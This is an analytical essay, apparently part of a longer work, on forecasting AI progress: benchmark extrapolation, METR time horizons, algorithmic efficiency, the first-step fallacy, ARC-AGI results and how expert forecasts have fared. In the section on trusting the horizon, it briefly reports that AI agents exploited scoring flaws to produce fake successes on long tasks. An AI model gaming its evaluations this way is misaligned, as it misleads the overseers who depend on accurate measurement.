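Suppose the best score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. If it keeps gaining 2 points a year, it will take 24 years to go from 2% to 50%. But we could also describe the rise as a doubling of the score, or as growth in the odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds rose from 0.0204 to 0.0417, a factor of 2.04. If they keep growing by that factor each year, the score will go from 2% to 50%, where the odds are 1, in ln(1/0.0204)/ln(2.04), or about 5.5 years.

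| Years after the 2% score | Straight line | Score doubles each year | Steady growth in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 128% | 60% |
| 8 | 18% | – | 86% |
| 10 | 22% | – | 96% |

The doubling curve is close to the log-odds curve at first but soon reaches impossible scores above 100%, while the log-odds curve slows down near the top. There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the log-odds curve. A standard model of tests, which Epoch AI uses, sets the log-odds of a right answer equal to s(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. If ability grows steadily and the questions are about equally hard, the log-odds grow steadily too.

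Real tests mix easy and hard questions. If half of the questions were easy and the other half nearly impossible, scores would rise quickly to about 50% and then stall, and the log-odds forecast would predict much too fast a rise from there.

Low scores are also noisy. On a test with 300 questions, 2% is 6 right answers and 4% is 12. If the counts had been 7 and 11, the log-odds forecast would reach 50% after 8 years instead of 5.5, and the straight-line forecast would reach it after 36 years instead of 24.

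Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he didn't appreciate this kind of scale. But a forecaster using a better scale can still get the rate wrong. By Todd's figures, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That multiplied the odds by about 23 in nine months, so a forecaster who expected them to double each year would have been far too slow.

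### METR's time horizon

A percentage score stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses a scale with no upper limit, the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, on this scale, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, then fits an S-shaped curve for the chance of success:

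p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the AI has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance for a half-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

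When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, and rarely at tasks that took over four hours. The horizon had grown almost exponentially, doubling about every seven months. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found nearly the same long-run rate, but faster rates for recent years. The last column shows how long the horizon would take at each rate to grow from 40 hours, about a working week, to 2,000 hours, about a working year.

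| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | From a working week to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 3.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |

The choice of starting date therefore changes the forecast by a factor of two, even though every row describes the same chart.

By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too short to measure the models reliably. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained only 19 tasks of more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. In May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,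 Shetty et al., November 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have horizons of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

### How far to trust the horizon

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, though some come from very few attempts or from guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the analysis. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

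A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This could make progress look too fast while models were passing through that range, but it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

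Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours because the AI had exploited a flaw in the scoring. *How to game the METR plot* says that AI companies train their models heavily on the kinds of task METR measures, so METR's chart may not reflect how well they do other work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this objection with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, his estimates of the METR-style horizon for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's. He converted these estimates from scores on an index that Epoch AI publishes, rather than using direct measurements by METR. Staff also give AI vague and sometimes impossible tasks, which would make any worker's horizon look short. His stronger point is that OpenAI's internal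 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would suggest. But people tend to hand over harder work as they find that a model can do more, which could also explain the slower growth.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person can do in a week.

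An AI's time horizon may not show whether an ambitious objective is within reach, because, as Cotra points out, most long projects consist of shorter ones. A program that takes a year to write consists largely of tasks that take a few weeks each, so an AI that can do those tasks and manage the project might finish the program without a one-year time horizon. Her possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

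A missing step can't be placed on METR's scale in advance, because nobody knows how long it takes until someone has completed it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in the same month as the horizon of about a working week. People had been trying for 167 years, but their failed attempts didn't show how long a proof would take. The chart didn't predict when that result would come, and it doesn't predict when AI will design a good evaluation. It is much better evidence about a large software project that engineers already know how to divide up.

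### One invention can look like steady progress

A smooth chart can make progress look like a steady series of small improvements, none of which matters much by itself. Algorithmic progress in language models looked like this. Researchers measure it by how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling about every eight months.

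Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold saving in computing power by removing modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most saved less than half the computing power, and several saved less in combination than the product of their separate savings. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten.

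They then compared transformers with the LSTM, a type of network that language researchers commonly used before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at a high level of error and 29-fold at a lower one, and their curves put it at 77-fold for the computing budgets of 2017. Extended to the budgets of 2023, they gave these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
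|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their shares are shares of the logarithm. Two changes account for 88% of it.

One invention can produce what looks like years of steady progress. Developers have been training transformers with about four times as much computing power each year. If they kept doing that with the same kind of transformer and stopped inventing anything, their methods would appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer.

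These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000, and better data and many small improvements that they didn't test could account for some of the difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, which seems too strong for evidence of this kind. But if the finding holds, the paper is right to infer that a better algorithm may bring little benefit until developers have enough computing power to use it.

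The finding matters most to planners when they are deciding whether the causes of a trend can continue. If most of the gain came from applying one invention at larger and larger scales, the trend could slow when growth in computing power slows. Restoring it might take another invention as important as the transformer, and past efficiency data can't show when that will come.

It also makes the next invention harder to recognise. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, because large ones are expensive. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but would do better at large scale. A laboratory that drops every idea that fails on a small model would discard these methods, much as the maze program discarded robots on the open route.

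Progress in other areas of computing may have been less concentrated. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed from half as much to about as much as better hardware, and that the improvements were mostly incremental, forming fairly smooth curves over years. She called her estimates optimistic, partly because fields with good measures are likely to progress quickly.

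### How often trends break

Grace later led a search for the opposite pattern, sudden jumps in progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on the 37 technological trends that AI Impacts examined. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new machine beat it by 150 units, that would count as a jump of about 150 years. They found ten clear jumps of more than a century, and five more of between ten and a hundred years.

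Some of the ten jumps depended on breakthroughs, such as the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a superconductor that worked at a surprisingly high temperature in 1987. Others relied mostly on existing technology. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was several times as large as any earlier ship, but Isambard Kingdom Brunel used iron and steam power, which shipbuilders already understood. A planner who knew what Brunel was building could have foreseen the jump, even though the trend alone didn't predict it.

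The researchers found fifteen jumps in 37 trends, but they had gone looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes starting from about ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been discontinuous, and AI Impacts (2015) warns that the project doesn't estimate how common jumps are in an arbitrary trend. They are presumably rarer in an ordinary trend. The survey shows that large jumps happen, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is next year.

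AI capabilities have kept improving steadily, but at a faster rate since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The growth of METR's time horizon also sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three of Epoch AI's four measures, two straight lines best described the trend, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth, a test of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data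 from before reasoning models. The three that did mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results, so other skills may not have sped up as much.

Reasoning models therefore changed the slope of a trend that had looked like good evidence. A forecaster who extended the old trend from April 2024 would have correctly predicted that AI would keep improving, but the forecast would have been about 14 points too low after two years, which is most of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The new trend may not have lasted long either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

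## Missing steps and misjudged goals

Even an unbroken trend may not lead to the goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the belief that an early success shows the remaining steps are achievable the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, argued that the whole field was committing it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his complaint that researchers imagined themselves "inching along a continuum" towards AI, with even trivial improvements to a program bringing them closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

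A monkey that climbs a tree gets closer to the Moon, and a taller tree would get it a little closer. But climbing can take it only a small part of the way, and nothing it learns in the tree helps it build a rocket.

Bar-Hillel made a similar complaint in 1958, after John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, described a program that would use common-sense facts to plan a trip from a desk at home to the airport. In his reply, reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), Bar-Hillel thought the gap between McCarthy's general programme and its execution was enormous, even for this simple case, and doubted that anyone had taken "even the first step" in bridging it.

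### Two summer projects

The field began with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which asked for ten men and two months to study how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposal said only that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, though people sometimes retell it as a promise to build a thinking machine by the end of the summer.

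The proposal was more clearly wrong about the obstacles. McCarthy and colleagues thought the major one was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers, rather than a lack of machine capacity. Capacity turned out to matter enormously. The proposal's third topic was networks of artificial neurons, the ancestors of today's models, but according to Mitchell these methods began to solve many hard problems only around 2010, when researchers had huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better ways of training. Nobody could have shown in 1955 that this was the right approach. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, McCarthy said that "AI was harder than we thought".

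The second plan looked much more like engineering. In July 1966 Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, set out how a group of summer workers at MIT would build a significant part of a system that could see. He chose the task partly because he could divide it into pieces for people to work on independently, and he put names against each piece. The program would work roughly as follows:

1. Measure colour and texture at points in the picture.
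2. Join neighbouring points into regions with "constant" surface properties.
3. Trace the boundary of each region and describe its curves.
4. Match the regions against descriptions of known objects.

In July the program would handle balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, then to tools and cups.

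The problem already appears in the step from July to August. On a plain brick, each region corresponds to one face. On a cigarette pack, the writing and coloured bands split a face into many regions, and a program may have to identify the object as a pack before it can group them correctly. Papert saw some of this. He wrote that separating objects from background could not in practice be split from describing the regions, but he still put identification last. Computers could not reliably recognise everyday objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s, and they did it with networks trained on very large collections of labelled pictures, rather than by completing Papert's list.

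Leslie Lamport, who later won the Turing Award for other work, wrote one of the pieces. In *Summer Vision Programs*, he says he doesn't remember the memo describing his programs and that it is "of no technical interest".

George Low's group at NASA, like Papert, divided a large goal into parts. The difference is that most of Apollo's parts resembled something that already worked, such as a missile's guidance system, whereas several of Papert's were only names for things nobody had built. Mitchell recalls that the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about this in 1976, when he criticised colleagues for giving their routines names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a routine "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it understood something.

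### The same charge against methods that worked

The first-step fallacy is a real mistake, but recognising it doesn't help a planner predict which first steps will fail. Neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s handled simple examples but did badly on complex ones. A critic in 1990 could fairly have compared them to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, and would have seemed right for about twenty years. With more data and computing power, the same family of methods later recognised speech, translated text and predicted the shapes of proteins.

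Critics can also conclude that a task is impossible for machines when current machines are only too slow for it. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that no one could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against human players.

Some of Mitchell's own examples have held up better than others. In 2021 she listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. She also cited a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence" to illustrate the fallacy. The next year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a descendant of GPT-3. Housekeeping robots have yet to arrive, but GPT-3 was therefore a step toward conversational companions, at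 least.

How much an early success should raise a planner's confidence depends on how often methods that eventually fail also start well. Suppose a new method has a 20% chance of reaching the goal, and 90% of the methods that reach it do well on easy cases early on. If 60% of the methods that fail also start well, a good start raises the chance of success only to about 27%. If only 10% of them do, the chance rises to 69%. People who commit the first-step fallacy assume something like the second case. Dreyfus assumed something closer to the first, but nobody has counted how many failed methods started well.

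*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, describes the opposite mistake, in which people keep working ineffectively on the real problem when they would do better to work on neighbouring problems until the key parts of the real one become clear. This is close to Stanley and Lehman's advice. It also makes it harder to accuse someone of climbing a tree, because collecting a useful stepping stone can look exactly the same.

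### Puzzles that bigger models could not solve

Many researchers now make a version of Dreyfus's argument about language models. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a panel report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The article describes gaps in long-term planning, continual learning and basic understanding of the real world. About 60% of respondents expected that at least half of the methods in a system with human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic.

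According to van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked at companies, so most were probably not training the largest models. That might make them less informed, or less inclined to believe their employer's plans. The bigger problem is that "current approaches" has no fixed meaning, so a respondent could count a new training method either as part of the current approach or as something it lacked.

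François Chollet's version is easier to check because he designed a test for it. He thinks the important ability is working out an unfamiliar task from very little experience. In his ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Models had grown enormously in those years, so this was good evidence that size alone wouldn't produce the ability.

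Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7%. Chollet called it a "surprising and important step-function increase". He and his colleagues made two harder versions of the test, and the scores on those rose as well:

| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner, 2026) |
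| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported the 24% in *ARC Prize 2025* and argued that what AI could reason about still depended on what its training had covered. Faisal (2026) reports the next year's winning score in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, found in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 0.5%. One could naturally have concluded that the models lacked something basic.

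The models failed partly because they lost their own earlier reasoning. In July OpenAI found that the standard software for running ARC-AGI-3 did not retain this reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping it and turning on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings as fair but ruled out software made specially for the test.

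GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September even with the standard software, so memory settings don't account for everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that when the model's reasoning was preserved, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Such claims call for caution, since the people who had studied the gap most closely misjudged how long part of it would last.

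No single discovery seems to have closed the gap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked competition system built on an open model. The system combined agents that write and test small programs, notes saved in files, compression to fit the model onto limited hardware, and some reinforcement learning. It also used the symbolic methods that survey respondents expected, but in an unexpected way, with the neural network writing the programs itself.

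### World models and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop a different ingredient, world models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him defining a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. LeCun says language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he cites as evidence the continued lack of domestic robots and level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person can.

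By his definition, language models have acquired limited world models. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code while it played one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, a maze with guards. GPT-6 Astra wrote one program to model how the guards moved and another to check its predictions against what happened. It had to form that model during the game, so it cannot simply have remembered the answer.

A grid with fixed rules is very different from a kitchen, though. A domestic robot has to predict how a wet plate will slip or a bag will sag, from noisy video and touch, and nobody can write the rules for that in a few lines of code. The absence of such robots is still fair evidence for LeCun's narrower claim, but it doesn't show that the missing part is a world model of the sort AMI Labs is building. A lack of robot data, cheap hardware or reliability could produce the same result. AAAI's 2025 chapter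 on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) said that researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks, and saw no intrinsic obstacle.

### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn mainly by imitating what people have written. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they cannot keep learning from the results of their own actions once they are in use. A model starts each conversation with the same weights, the numbers set during training, whereas a person who makes a mistake at work usually does better the next day.

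In *Continual Learning*, Henning treats this as the missing piece of AGI and says it makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict. He says progress on storing long-term memories was effectively zero.

By December 2026 developers had found a way around part of the problem. Frieder's agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which they reread later. Their weights do not change in response to the games they play. Taking notes works well for anything an agent can write down, such as which button opens a door. It is less clear that notes can replace practice for a skill that is hard to put into words, or that a model could make use of several years of notes from a job. The workaround has removed some of the failures that Sutton's argument predicts, but these systems still lack the ingredient itself.

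Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes the broader complaint in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example is a model that introduces a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He compares such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but will probably have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100.

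Sutskever doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He said he had ideas about what was missing but couldn't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can check whether he is right.

His example is out of date, since the best agents now complete software tasks that take people about a working week. But they could have gained this ability by practising on far more software tasks, as his first student did. A better test is whether skill carries over to work that developers can't easily train on. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR supports his view. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games counts somewhat against it, although the model had vastly more training data than any human player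 had seen. This evidence doesn't settle Sutskever's claim, which is also hard to test because "generalisation" covers so much.

### Are reasoning models a breakthrough?

Who is right in many of these disputes depends on how one classifies reasoning models. To train one, developers give a language model problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out a long series of steps, the computer grades the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to good answers more likely. Over huge numbers of problems, the model learns to try several approaches and correct its own mistakes.

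There is evidence for a breakthrough beyond the ARC scores. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. The underlying model was the same before and after, so a larger model or more text cannot explain the gain. ARC Prize has described the invention of reasoning systems as on par with that of language models.

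But none of the method's parts was new. Reinforcement learning was decades old, researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps, and several laboratories had already trained models on their own correct solutions. The method also needed a strong model to start from. When DeepSeek applied similar training to a model with 32 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, the smaller model scored only 47% on the contest. The two models differed in other ways, but years of scaling had probably made the new training worthwhile.

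Reasoning models don't quite qualify as a breakthrough in the sense used so far, because researchers already had the method and were trying it. They are closer to AlphaFold, whose builders had most of the pieces but could not show beforehand that these would be enough. Calling reasoning models more of the same would be just as misleading, because larger language models trained only on more text would probably still have had low ARC scores.

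The sceptics were right that the approach of 2023 lacked something, but many misjudged how far away the missing piece was or how different it would be from that approach.

### The case that present methods will suffice

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. One side thinks developers need only scale up the current approach enough and improve it incrementally along the way. They can point to scaling laws, which have held remarkably well, and to several supposed limits that developers have since passed.

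AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists the problems that remain before AGI. It uses a definition of AGI that scores models on the abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The article judges the largest remaining problems, visual processing and continual learning, to be tractable.

A list of gaps is much more useful than general confidence in scale, but the total score can mislead. The definition weights ten abilities equally, so a model could reach 90% while scoring zero on long-term memory. Someone who extended the line from 27% to 57% would commit the first-step fallacy if they expected it to reach 100% soon, since there might be no known way to supply the last ability.

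The optimists' position also risks becoming impossible to refute. If reasoning training, saved notes and compaction all count as incremental improvements, almost any future invention could too. Sceptics have the same problem when they call each of these a departure from scaling. To make a claim that could be proved wrong, either side would have to say beforehand which change would count as a new approach.

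Some sceptics go further and argue that current systems may be unable to invent the architecture that would replace them. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 make it hard to claim that these systems can't find new ideas at all. But a new architecture may be harder to test than a proof, which a computer can check step by step, because developers may have to train a large model to find out whether the architecture works.

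### Four questions about the remaining steps

These cases suggest four questions that a planner can ask while some steps toward a goal are still missing. The answers below use only what people could have known at the date shown.

| Question | Moon landing, 1961 | Summer Vision Project, 1966 | General AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts list the remaining steps? | Yes | Yes, in detail | Partly, and they disagree |
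| Has the list stayed stable? | The route was open, but the main parts were familiar | The list was new | Some items have gone, others remain under changing names |
| Does each part have a working example? | Mostly, in missiles and satellites | No | No, for general household robots and lasting learning on the job |
| Does the measure still track the goal near its end? | Yes, in flights at rising speeds | Doubtful, since plain bricks are unlike cups | Doubtful, since models can master a test without being AGI |

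The first question is the easiest to satisfy and probably the least informative, since Papert's memo would satisfy it. Asking for a working example of each part would have revealed the problem, because somebody could have tested the region-finding program on a single cigarette pack in the first week.

For general AI, it is harder than it looks to judge whether the list of missing steps is stable. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which LeCun, then still at Meta, asked for world models, consistent memory, planning, reasoning, and systems that are safe by design. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* lists continual learning, world models and reasoning among the gaps Hassabis has named. A sceptic's list, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, has no separate entry for reasoning but includes hierarchical planning, continual learning,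 learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Common sense, which Dreyfus considered the great obstacle, no longer appears by name, though "world models" includes much of the same knowledge.

Removing an item from the list because somebody has solved it is a good sign. New items are a worse sign, since they suggest that nobody had seen the whole problem. Renamed items are weak evidence either way.

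The ARC tests illustrate the fourth question. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that mastering the test would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite aims. It repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's result. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which has no agreed measure.

A goal that fails the checklist may still be close. In 2023 nobody could have shown that training on checkable problems would be enough to beat Chollet's puzzles, but it was enough in less than two years. Failing the checklist is a better reason to widen the range of forecast dates than to move them all later. It may also be a reason to split the goal up. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* suggests forecasting capabilities such as continual learning and world models separately, instead of treating AGI as one event. An AI that can complete a month-long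 software project would then pass most of the four questions, while a robot that can clean any kitchen would still fail at least one.

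## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasters have been predicting when AI will gain individual capabilities for about ten years, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. Since 2024, most of the wrong forecasts about capabilities have predicted slower progress than occurred, with the largest errors in mathematics. The forecasts that predicted change too early were mostly about jobs and public opinion, or came from people who run AI companies.

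### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and ran another survey in December 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every task. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

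Thirteen years is a large change in a forecast over one year. Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something, but they shouldn't know in advance which way the change will go, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year can choose it now.

The wording of a question also affects the answers a great deal. The same researchers put the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys and warns that respondents may be unusually optimistic about their field, though recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that each respondent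 gave only three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analysts had to choose a curve to fit through them and a way to combine thousands of curves. The 2047 date partly reflects those choices.

It is too early to judge the 2047 forecast, but one forecast from the December 2024 round is already far off. According to Todd, over 1,000 researchers took part, and their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem like a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician working with AI proved that hypothesis 28 years before the median date.

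The researchers' median of 2054 still left some chance of 2026. If the yearly chance is constant and adds up to 50% over 30 years, the chance within the first two years is 1 − 2^(−2/30), or about 4.5%. One surprise of that size could be bad luck, but an earlier forecast in the same subject had also been too late. Gizmodo reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in 2025.

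### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts that could be checked later. The panel's 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists answer five or six questions a month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as do members of the public.

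In the panel's first wave, participants forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath at the end of 2030. The median forecast was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. AI systems had passed 90% by September 2026.

In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. On that count, 53% would mean eight solved, a difference of only three problems.

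The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is more revealing, because the experts had a long trend to work from. In April and May 2026, they predicted what the 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

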